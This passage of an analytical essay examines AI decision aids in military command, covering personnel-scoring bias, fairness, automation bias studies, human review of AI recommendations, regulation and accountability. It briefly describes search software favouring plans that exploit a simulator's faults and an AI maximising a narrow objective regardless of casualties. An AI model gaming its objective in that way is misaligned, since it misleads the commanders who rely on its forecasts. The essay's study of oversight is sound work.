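Past assignments can also reverse the scores. Suppose that hard missions carry a 5% risk and easy ones 1%, whoever goes. A sensible commander gives the best soldiers a hard mission eight times out of ten, and the weaker ones a hard mission two times out of ten. The best soldiers then have an average risk of 4.2% and the weaker ones 1.8%. A program that ignored the difficulty of the missions would give the two groups scores close to the 4% and 2% in the example. It would recommend sending the weaker soldiers every time,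 and their risk would average 3% if half the missions were hard. The analysts who studied Bomber Command avoided this mistake by comparing crews on the same raid.

Gelder and colleagues describe the same problem in personnel records. Women could not serve in some American combat jobs until recently, so old records contain no women with long careers in those jobs. A model trained on those records may predict that women in such jobs will soon leave. The screening software in the British case study systematically favoured applicants from certain backgrounds because its training data reflected past recruitment. Correcting typing errors wouldn't help in either case, since the records may accurately describe how the army used to treat people.

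Programs also use substitutes for the quality that matters. Gelder and colleagues imagine that recruits from Minnesota do better in the cold-water part of Navy SEAL training than recruits from Hawaii. A model might then score people by home state. But some Minnesotans hate cold water, some Hawaiians cope well with it, and hardly anyone chooses where they grow up. Testing each recruit in cold water would be fairer and more accurate. For promotions, Gelder and colleagues suggest role-playing exercises based on the officer's future job. The equivalent for a patrol is a rehearsal, in which the commander can watch each soldier do the task.

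Distribution shift affects personnel scores too. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, give the example of a system trained on rural areas and then used in a city without retraining. Similarly, a soldier's score based on mountain patrols may be of little use for predicting how clearing houses would go for that soldier.

### Fairness measures that conflict

An army could try to solve these problems by requiring its software to be fair, but it would have to choose a definition of fairness. Cabreros and colleagues conclude from research on the subject that there are many definitions, that satisfying one usually means violating another, and that enforcing any of them usually makes the predictions less accurate.

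An invented example shows why. One hundred regular soldiers and 100 reservists apply for a demanding course. Sixty of the regulars would pass, but only 30 of the reservists would, because they have had less time to train. In each group, a tool selects 80% of the applicants who would pass and 20% of those who would fail.

| | Regulars | Reservists |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would pass the course | 60 | 30 |
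| Selected by the tool | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those selected who pass | 86% | 63% |

The tool treats capable applicants equally, in that regulars and reservists who would pass have the same 80% chance of selection. But it selects fewer reservists, and those it selects fail much more often than the regulars it selects, which may convince instructors that reservists are poor soldiers. If the army sets a stricter standard for reservists to raise their pass rate, it will turn away more reservists who would have passed. If it selects 56 from each group, it will accept more reservists who are likely to fail. Better predictions would narrow these differences, but as long as the tool makes mistakes and the groups differ, the army can't remove all of them at once.

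The Pentagon's aims conflict in the same way. Cabreros and colleagues identify three: careers should be free of discrimination, advancement should depend on merit, and the forces should reflect the country's population. They found these policies too vague to express mathematically and recommended more specific ones, along with audits of the algorithms and their training data. Gelder and colleagues warn that correcting a model's results for particular groups may be lawful only in limited circumstances.

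Cabreros and colleagues nevertheless prefer decisions made with software to decisions made by people alone, because an auditor can test and constrain an algorithm. This is a good argument for promotions, where board members have too many files to read and can't fully explain their own scores. It is weaker for patrols, where commanders can use a written rota, which requires no prediction and which anyone can check in a minute.

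### Private health data and visible lists

A mission list can reveal private information even if nobody publishes the scores behind it. Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning in Military Personnel Management*, warn that accurate predictions can expose mental health conditions or a pregnancy. If a soldier who always goes on patrol stays behind three times, the rest of the platoon will start guessing why. The commander could learn something the soldier has told only a doctor or doesn't yet know.

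A medical officer can reduce this problem by telling the commander only whether a soldier is fit for a task, and for how long. The commander rarely needs the diagnosis, and a selection program can work without it.

Gelder and colleagues' longer study advises developers to ask why each item of data was collected and what limits applied at the time. A soldier who told a doctor about nightmares to get treatment did not offer that information for choosing patrols. In the British case study, applicants have to share their social media profiles, and many would not realise how much they were revealing. The study's specialists advised explaining why the system needed the information, as a condition of informed consent. Soldiers are in a worse position than these applicants, who can still withdraw.

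### Should soldiers see their scores?

The 2021 presentation includes an officer called Jane Doe, who asks for her score and how the software calculated it. The service could show her the algorithm, the fitted model or the data. A formula might mean little to her without the data, but the full data would reveal information about other officers. The problem is worse on an eight-person list, because a soldier who learns that he ranks first also learns that the other seven rank below him.

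There are still good reasons to tell soldiers. They may spot a mistake in their files, such as an injury still listed a year after it healed. Officers in the American promotion system already have to check that their files are accurate and complete. And nobody can properly volunteer for a mission while the army hides an estimate of how dangerous it will be for them.

A risk score shown on its own misleads. A soldier told of a 4% casualty risk, twice that of the others, may lose confidence or refuse to go, although the score could be noise. A sensible rule would be to show soldiers the data about themselves, the factors that affect the score, and how often such scores have been wrong. If the army would be embarrassed to show them the error rate, it shouldn't use the score to pick patrols.

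### Gaming the score

One drawback of openness is that people change their behaviour once they know the criteria. In the captain's story, the Army keeps its retention programme quiet, partly because other good officers might pretend to be leaving in order to get an offer. Some leaders object that secrecy will cause more resentment when soldiers learn that colleagues with similar records received money. Both concerns are reasonable, and the story leaves them unresolved.

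Soldiers could cheat to avoid a patrol or to be picked for one. A soldier who wanted to stay in camp could report sleeping badly, while one who didn't want to let friends down could hide a painful knee. False reports would also make health tools less reliable if they depend on what soldiers say about themselves, such as how sleepy they feel.

Superiors can manipulate scores too, and have more power to do so. A sergeant could protect a favourite by reporting poor fitness, or send a troublemaker out repeatedly by rating him highly. Existing rating systems already need safeguards against milder manipulation. Gelder and colleagues report that the Air Force limits how many officers a senior rater may mark "Definitely Promote", because raters would otherwise give the mark too freely. Board members then try to guess whether an officer missed the mark only because the rater had run out. A quota on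 patrol ratings would lead to the same guessing, and a sergeant with one "safe" rating left would have to decide which soldier got it.

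## Deciding with the forecast in hand

A commander who receives a forecast can follow it, adjust it or set it aside. In the village attack, the software gives the armoured plan an 85% chance of success and the night plan 60%. Suppose the commander values holding the village at 80 killed and wounded. By the earlier formula, the armoured plan is worth 0.85 × 80 − 35, or 33, and the night plan 0.60 × 80 − 20, or 28, so the armoured plan is better if the forecast is right. But the commander has attacked along similar roads and thinks the armoured plan's chance is nearer 70%. That would reduce its worth to 21 and make the night plan through the woods the better choice. The plans are equal when the armoured plan's chance is about 79%. The software's estimate is above that figure and the commander's is below it, so the choice depends on which estimate to trust.

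### Statistical rules and expert judgement

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate about such disagreements with a book in 1954. He compared two ways of predicting what a person would do, such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. An expert could study the case and form a judgement, or a clerk could put a few facts into a fixed formula. In the roughly 20 studies Meehl found, the formula nearly always predicted at least as well as the expert. William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and behaviour. Depending on how they counted, the formula was clearly more accurate in between a third and nearly half of the studies, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%.

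Much of a formula's advantage over an expert comes from consistency. It gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert's answer can change with tiredness or the memory of the last case. But a formula needs many similar cases to learn from, results that come back soon enough to correct it, and causes that stay the same.

Combat offers few similar cases. A parole board sees thousands of prisoners, while a battalion commander may lead only a handful of attacks in a career. Lawrence's test of Dupuy's model used 76 battalion-sized fights, spread over 65 years.

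Feedback is at least faster, because the battalion will know on Thursday morning whether it holds the village. But it will learn the result of only one plan, and may never find out why the defenders ran or stayed.

The causes of success are the least stable of all. At Bomber Command, experience seems to have protected crews early in the war, until the Germans changed their guns. Unlike a disease, the enemy may also change its behaviour because of the forecast.

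None of this makes the commander's own estimate more reliable. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly concluded that it is trustworthy only where events follow regular patterns and people get enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A formula needs almost the same conditions, so where combat lacks them, both the forecast and the commander's estimate deserve less confidence.

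Some parts of an attack do meet the conditions. Armies have often measured how long vehicles take to drive five kilometres and how fast a company uses ammunition. It therefore helps to break the forecast into steps. The 85% might combine a 97% chance that the vehicles arrive on time, a 95% chance that engineers clear the roadblock and a 92% chance that the defenders then give way. If the commander accepts the first two figures but estimates the overall chance at 70%, he or she is putting the last one at about 76%. The disagreement is then about whether the defenders will give way, where the software has the least evidence.

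In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) makes a similar distinction between puzzles and mysteries, which he takes from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether an object in a photograph is a tank, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what the enemy commander intends, has no answer that anyone can check in advance. Pfaff, of the US Army War College, thinks reliability tests suit puzzles. For mysteries, he wants staffs to judge whether people working with the software notice what matters, explain it plausibly and correct themselves as the battle changes.

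He is right that one result proves little, since a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have been lucky. But his approach should not replace scoring. By Thursday everybody knows whether the defenders held, so an army can score a long series of such forecasts. "Fit" has no agreed unit, and a vendor could claim it far more easily than a good Brier score.

### Are people and software better together?

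*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, as one might expect of an officer with a forecast. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

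The results below use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A positive figure means people with AI did better than the comparison.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
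| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 (may be chance) |

People working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. They still did better than people working without AI, which is the comparison a vendor will quote. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.64 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it.

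Two tasks from one experiment in the review show how this happens. When identifying birds, an AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 81% of the time, and together they were right 90% of the time. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%. If the errors were independent, at least one partner would have been right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The people judging birds came close to that limit because they could usually tell when to trust themselves, while those judging reviews could not and would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

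Knowing when to overrule the software takes much the same skill as making the forecast, so an officer who is worse than the software at predicting battles will probably also be poor at spotting its mistakes. Few officers know whether they predict battles better than the software, because nobody has scored their forecasts.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the person and the AI the parts of the task each does better, instead of having both answer in full and the person choose. Only three of their experiments tried this, and the average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. The approach still suits the village case, where the software could estimate times and supplies while officers estimate how the defenders will behave.

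The individual results varied greatly, and none of the averages comes from combat. The experiments also predate today's AI. If software alone now beats people at more tasks, then by the same pattern people would gain more from using it and lose more by overruling it.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Researchers have named two opposite mistakes that people make with a machine's advice. Automation bias is following the advice when other evidence shows it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it when it is better than one's own judgement.

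Trusting automated systems too much and wrongly rejecting their output have both killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The batteries' automated systems failed, and established practice was to leave them on their automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

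Horowitz and Kahn studied these mistakes by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

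People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they have learned. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the result for the most knowledgeable is probably less certain than the rest. For an army, the people who know a little are the main worry, because a half-day course on a new planning tool could move officers from healthy suspicion to overconfidence.

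In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer, the cadets switched to the AI's advice when it was wrong 8.3% of the time (95% range 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for other differences.

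The cadets also changed their answer more often when the source had "undergone extensive testing" (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still being tested (4.6%). The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Whether the source was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets.

The researchers think military education may explain the gap, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. The adjustment for practice scores should have accounted for this, but five pictures are a rough measure of ability. Timing may also have mattered, because the civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots made AI familiar.

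The study's figure for algorithm aversion is harder to accept. The study reports aversion in 44.4% of cadets' rounds and 45.1% of civilians', and concludes that it was much more common than automation bias. The cadets' percentage comes from 229 cases in 516 rounds. But 516 is close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. To reach 229 cases, cadets would have had to reject correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The experiment therefore provides decent evidence about automation bias but very little about aversion.

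Paul Lushenko has studied what American cadets and officers think of such systems. One of his studies is a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined system and records which versions people prefer. Kahn and colleagues summarise his findings as showing that cadets and officers trust AI in theory and hold conservative views about how the military should use and supervise it. That is reassuring, but an officer who answers cautiously in a survey may still approve whatever is on the screen when tired.

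*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* describes an experiment for the Australian Army that came closer to a decision to fire. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed trainee officers short video clips in which the trainees guarded a reconnaissance team and had to decide whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. In the first round, 54 trainees watched clear footage and made the right decision 77.6% of the time. Another 27 then watched a darker, blurred version and made the right decision 69.4% of the time.

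The labels had no significant effect in either round, even where the trainees badly needed help. One figure held an oddly shaped camera that looked like a weapon. For the clear footage, the researchers estimated from their model that the chance of a right decision was 94% when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when he held the camera. A correct label might have saved the photographer, but the trainees mostly relied on what they thought they saw. They were also confident, even when wrong, and more so with the blurred footage.

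The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Participants made only about 50 decisions with each type of label in the blurred version of the harder clips, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The clips also lasted about 20 seconds, which some trainees found slow. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Users could abandon a battle forecast for the same reason, since some plans given an 85% chance of success will fail even if the tool is well calibrated.

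All these experiments asked people to identify something they could see. A commander choosing between the road and the woods is judging events that have not happened yet, so the staff cannot check before the attack which choice is correct.

### Does command need a kind of reasoning that AI lacks?

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Hunter and Bowen argue that better data and faster computers won't make AI fit for command, because AI uses the wrong kind of logic. Their argument depends on three types of inference.

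Deduction applies a general rule to a case. If enemy doctrine puts two machine guns on the main approach to a village, and the defenders follow doctrine, two guns cover that approach. Induction generalises from examples. If the defenders left nine of the last ten villages after heavy shelling, they will probably leave this one. Gallitelli notes that military intelligence relies on both, studying an enemy's doctrine and recent operations.

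Abduction starts from an observation and looks for the explanation that fits best. Suppose a scout sees smoke from six chimneys but no footprints outside the doors. An officer with no rule or record of similar cases to rely on might still conclude that somebody wants empty houses to look occupied. Hunter and Bowen hold that war demands abduction, that machine learning is inductive, and that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other. They conclude that AI will be of limited use in both tactical and strategic command. Johnson's *Automating the OODA* argues similarly that command involves much more than cheap data and inductive machine logic.

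The argument is strong against a program like Coban's classification trees. Such a program's table has a column for the force ratio but none for footprints, so it can't account for a possible trick, even with more battles in the table.

Hunter and Bowen's argument is weaker against current language models. They were writing about narrow AI, programs built for one kind of task, and they say in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction. The boundary between the two has since become much less clear. A language model can read the scout's report, suggest that the houses are decoys or that snow has covered the footprints, and propose a way of telling which is true. It learned to do this by induction, from patterns in text, but a program trained inductively can still produce explanations, just as a person who learned from examples can.

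How often the model's top-ranked explanation is true matters more to the battalion than whether the model is "really" reasoning abductively. To measure this, testers could give officers and models the same incomplete reports from past operations, with names and places changed, and ask each for ranked explanations with probabilities. They could then compare the answers with what the enemy was actually doing. None of the experiments described so far did this.

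Hunter and Bowen treat undecidability as the biggest obstacle. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every instance of it, and they cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can produce such problems. If a card game can be undecidable, war certainly can. But the proof only rules out a program that guarantees an answer in every possible position. Human players can't guarantee one either, and they still play well. The standard for a commander is much lower, since a decision only has to be better than the alternatives and made in time.

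The reply that commanders make mistakes too is also reasonable. Abduction, or inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence, can lead to a false conclusion, and the explanation that seems to fit best is sometimes the one the commander hoped for. In 2022, American analysts misjudged the Ukrainians' will to fight, even though they could use every form of human reasoning. Anyone who argues for keeping software out of command has to show that officers reason better without it, not only that the software's reasoning is incomplete.

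Pfaff also thinks that command needs abduction, but he draws a more practical conclusion. He expects machines to take over most of the work of finding the enemy and comparing strengths, while soldiers spend more time proposing and challenging explanations of what the enemy intends. His conclusion seems the better one, although a language model could also help propose explanations.

### A recommendation that looks wrong

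A commander will be most tempted to overrule the software when its plan looks foolish. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, explains why overruling it then may be a mistake. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the experts watching. Fan Hui, a professional player, said that humans never played the move because it was bad. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it. Commentators later judged that the move had won the game.

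Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military software to show it too. If he is right, an experienced officer would reject the plans that offer the greatest advantage. The officer could defend that decision by the profession's accepted standards, and would never find out how much advantage the battalion had lost.

AlphaGo's surprising moves were unusually well supported, however, because it could practise under the exact rules of Go, with a clear result every time. A later version played itself 4.9 million times. A combat simulator only approximates war, and a search through thousands of plans tends to favour those that exploit its errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 top-ranked plans look wrong to an experienced officer, and 10 of them are brilliant while 90 exploit a fault in the simulator. Rejecting all 100 would be sensible, even though it discards the 10 brilliant ones,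 but rejecting surprising moves in Go would be a mistake because the simulator there has no faults.

In one of Simpson's own examples, an AI pilot beat a human 5–0 in simulated dogfights, partly by flying straight at its opponent and firing just before they passed. Air forces forbid this in training because the aircraft may collide. It is hard to tell whether the tactic is brilliant or works mainly because nobody can die in a simulator.

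When an odd plan scores well, the commander should ask why. If the reason is a gap between two enemy positions, a scout can check whether the gap exists. If the staff can't find a reason, they can run the plan in a second simulator with different assumptions.

The software's objective may also explain the oddity. AlphaGo chose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one because its designers had built it only to maximise its chance of winning. Software that maximises only the chance of holding the village would likewise recommend a plan with any number of extra casualties if it raised that chance by one percentage point. A commander who values holding the village at 80 casualties would accept at most 0.8 of an extra casualty, on average, for the same gain.

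### Working procedures

These findings suggest some habits for a headquarters. No trial has shown that adopting them all improves commanders' decisions, so each habit needs its own justification.

The commander should write down an estimate before seeing the software's. People who see a number first tend to keep their own estimate close to it, and the headquarters then loses a second opinion without noticing. If two estimates are each typically wrong by 15 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 11. If the commander has moved towards the software's figure and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 14, which is little better than either estimate alone.

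In the village example, the average of 85% and 70% is about 78%, just under the 79% at which the two plans are equal. Because the result is so close, the commander has reason to spend the next hour finding out more about the road.

The staff should then ask what the model leaves out. It may have no input for a new minefield, a drone unit that arrived yesterday or an exhausted company commander. If the missing factor is central to the plan, as drones are to the night plan, the commander should set that forecast aside.

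The staff should also ask for a range and a rival plan. If the night plan's 60% is sound, a range of 80% to 90% for the armoured plan would settle the choice, because every value is above the 79% threshold. A range of 70% to 90% would leave it open. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to performance on average, so displaying a range isn't enough, and somebody has to work out whether the decision changes within it. Ideally, the staff should draft the rival plan before seeing the software's plan, or the rival may be only a small variation on it.

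An override, meaning a recorded decision to depart from what the system recommends, should rest on a specific fact that the model lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go on Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. People are too quick to think they have found such an exception. A commander could base an override on a scout's report of heavy engines behind the village at ten o'clock, but not on a feeling that the figure is optimistic. The commander should still ask what prompted the feeling, because experienced officers sometimes notice things before they can name them.

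A new fact usually means the staff should adjust the forecast. Earlier, the armoured plan had a 76% chance of success, because the intelligence officer was 80% sure that the attackers would face 100 defenders (an 85% chance of success) rather than 200 (40%). If the engines reduce the officer's confidence to 50%, the plan's chance falls to 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 40%, or about 63%. The staff must then adjust the night plan's forecast in the same way before comparing the two, because extra defenders would make both attacks harder.

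Meehl's strict rule suits formulas with a long record of success. A new battle tool has no such record, so averaging its forecast with the commander's estimate is a reasonable start. The headquarters can change the weights as evidence comes in. To collect that evidence, it should log every override and score it later, recording the software's forecast, the commander's estimate, the fact behind the override and the result.

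The headquarters can score only the forecasts for plans that the battalion carried out. Suppose it carried out ten plans, the software gave each an 80% chance of success, the commander gave each 50%, and five succeeded. The software's Brier score is 0.34 and the commander's is 0.25. Ten plans are too few to prove much, but a brigade that pools its logs from exercises could learn within a year or two whether its officers resemble the people judging birds or those judging hotel reviews.

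### When approval becomes a formality

All of this takes time. The battalion has until Thursday, but an officer approving air strikes or moving reserves may have minutes, and software can now draft options within seconds.

If a recommendation arrives every four minutes and a proper check takes ten, an officer can check 40% of the 120 that arrive in an eight-hour shift. If 5% of the 120 are wrong and nothing marks them out, the officer can expect to catch two or three of the six errors at best. The officer will still have approved the rest, and every decision will be recorded as a human one.

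Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the same officer would find about one error every two shifts and might well stop looking. About 1.2 errors per shift would then get through, compared with 3.6 when an attentive officer checks the less reliable tool. The more reliable tool still does less harm in this example, unless its rare errors are much more serious.

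Screen design can also affect a commander's decision. In a fictional story in Military Strategy Magazine, a commander facing two simultaneous attacks finds that an AI has already drafted the strike orders, reassigned the air defences and filled in the message to NATO. She has made no decision, but accepting the plan now takes much less effort than changing it. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* uses "minotaur drift" to describe sliding into an arrangement where the machine leads and the human follows. It recommends allowing this arrangement below the strategic level only when someone has deliberately ordered it.

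People may also defer to a system willingly, partly to share the guilt if things go wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe this as "moral buffering". It makes officers more likely to approve plans, while the professional standards Simpson discusses make them more likely to reject unusual ones. Which effect is stronger will depend partly on whether the army punishes officers more for approving bad plans or for rejecting good ones.

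Even with enough time, a person can approve a system's output without exercising much judgement. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people as targets in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to check each one. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, think this claim was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important judgement was the choice of that level. An operator could spend ten minutes on each name and apply that level carefully without asking whether it was too low.

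A headquarters can protect some decisions from hasty approval by setting in advance how much review each kind needs. It might let officers approve a new supply route quickly, but require a written reason and a minimum review time for an attack on a populated place. It can also limit how many recommendations reach one person and make rejection the default if nobody answers. That default is suitable only when doing nothing is the safer choice, so it doesn't suit defence against an incoming missile.

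Exercises can test whether officers catch bad AI recommendations. Organisers could, for example, plant 20 bad recommendations among several hundred good ones and count how many of the bad ones the officers approve. If the officers approve 15, they need more time, fewer recommendations or better training, even if the procedure formally puts them in control.

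## Authorising a tool, keeping records and answering for the result

Somebody has to approve a forecasting tool before a headquarters uses it, and if an attack based on its forecasts fails, somebody has to explain why. Governments have written most of their rules on military AI for weapons, so those rules apply only partly, or not at all, to software that gives a commander a probability.

### Rules for software that fires nothing

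The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive covers weapons that attack targets without further human action, and weapons whose software finds or ranks targets for a person to choose. Software that ranks targets for a missile battery may therefore fall under it as part of the weapon. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, such as software that estimates the night plan has a 60% chance of success. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

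The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). That deadline passed on 3 September, so a buyer should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 text.

NSPM-11 covers forecasting aids because it applies to AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, lists rigorous testing throughout and commanders who "remain responsible at every level of command". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that agencies must ensure no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on. This rule would also help an inquiry, because a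 supplier could not quietly replace the model that the army had tested.

Commentators disagree about the memorandum's general direction, but they compare it with different earlier policies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares NSPM-11 with the Biden-era memorandum it replaced and describes a shift from caution to fast adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with the free hand Trump had earlier given AI companies and sees the administration becoming more careful.

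American targeting doctrine is changing too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg account of an unpublished revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas at present a human starts it. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

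Britain's Ministry of Defence has a broader policy, JSP 936, which covers AI across defence, including planning aids and personnel software. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so if a company sold the same fatigue monitor to an army and to a haulage firm, the Act could apply to the haulage firm's version.

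The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever software the staff used to plan it. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and a forecast doesn't relieve them of that duty. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Whether a planning aid counts is open to argument, but the case for counting it is stronger if it picks targets than if it estimates how long a march will take.

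International statements specifically about military AI are weaker. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019) recommended that people keep control and judgement in decisions with serious consequences for human life, and have enough time to exercise them. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits have produced voluntary declarations. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

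| Text | Does it reach a forecasting aid? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Only as part of a weapon system | Binds the Pentagon |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | Binds US agencies |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Binds Britain's Ministry of Defence |
| EU AI Act | Not if the use is exclusively military | Binding law |
| Law of armed conflict | It governs the attack, with or without software | Binding law |
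| Red Cross recommendations | Yes | Voluntary |
| UN resolution 79/239 | Yes | Not binding in itself |
| REAIM declarations | Yes | Voluntary |

Internal policies such as JSP 936 bind officials and officers, but they don't normally give a bereaved family or an injured civilian a right to sue.

### Approving a tool for a stated use

A British training case, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, works through a risk assessment for an imagined tool, much like the one in the village example, that uses battlefield data to recommend decisions to commanders. The case was produced with Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory, to start discussion among developers.

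The project team starts with a library of similar uses and their common ethical problems. It then asks what the system is for, why the army wants it, who will use it or be affected by it, and where and how it will operate. Next, the team works through question sheets based on the ministry's principles for responsible AI. It also describes a best case and a worst case. In the worst case, a commander under time pressure follows the system's recommendation to launch a strike. The data about civilian movements are flawed, many civilians die, and the strike fails.

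To prevent this, the team wants the system to indicate uncertainty, explain its recommendations, offer alternatives and quantify the risks. A human must approve any decision with a high risk to civilians. Independent examiners check the system, and audits continue after it enters service.

These steps are sensible, but a team could answer every question carefully without setting an error rate at which it would reject the tool. The case also doesn't address a conflict in its plan. The system is supposed to free several staff officers for other work, but they are the people most likely to notice that a report is out of date.

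An approval is more useful if staff can check its limits. For the battalion, it might allow the tool to be used for comparing attacks by 300 to 1,000 soldiers, using enemy reports less than 12 hours old, but not for estimating civilian harm or choosing individual soldiers. The army would have to test the tool within those limits and test it again after any change to the model. If the staff then used it with a two-day-old report, both they and the investigators in any inquiry would know that this was outside the approval.

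### A failed attack

Suppose the battalion's software gives the armoured plan an 85% chance of success, and the commander approves the plan. The forecast assumes 100 defenders, a count from a drone flight 36 hours earlier. Another 100 have since arrived. An analyst at brigade noticed their vehicles but recorded them in a system that isn't connected to the software. The attack fails, and 90 soldiers are killed or wounded.

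The failure alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, but the old count did change the decision. With the correct count of 200 defenders, the plan had only a 40% chance of success. If the commander considered the village worth 80 killed and wounded, the plan's expected value was 0.40 × 80 − 35, or −3, even with the original casualty estimate, so the commander should have rejected it.

The developer could have made the software allow for the age of its data. If there was a 2% chance in any hour that the second hundred would arrive, the chance that they hadn't come after 36 hours was 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. The forecast should then have been 0.48 × 85% + 0.52 × 40%, or about 62%. Even showing the age of the count on the screen would have helped. If the developer knew that users would read 85% as current and gave no warning, it shares the blame. If it gave a clear warning and the army switched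 it off to save space on the screen, the army takes most of that blame.

The buyer decided which systems the software would connect to and what the contract said about old data. An official who knew the brigade's reports were missing and approved the tool without telling its users made the mistake likely in every battalion that received it. That may be a more serious fault than anything the battalion's staff did.

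The intelligence officer's responsibility for not checking the second system depends on time and access. Failing to check it was careless if the officer had ten minutes, a login and a standing order to do so, but not if the officer had never heard of the system.

The commander chose the attack and so has to answer for it. This can mean explaining the decision honestly and accepting the consequences for their command, even if the commander was not at fault. An inquiry should ask whether the commander knew how old the count was, had time to send a scout, and had good reason to trust the tool. If brigade set a deadline that left no time for a scout, the inquiry should also ask why.

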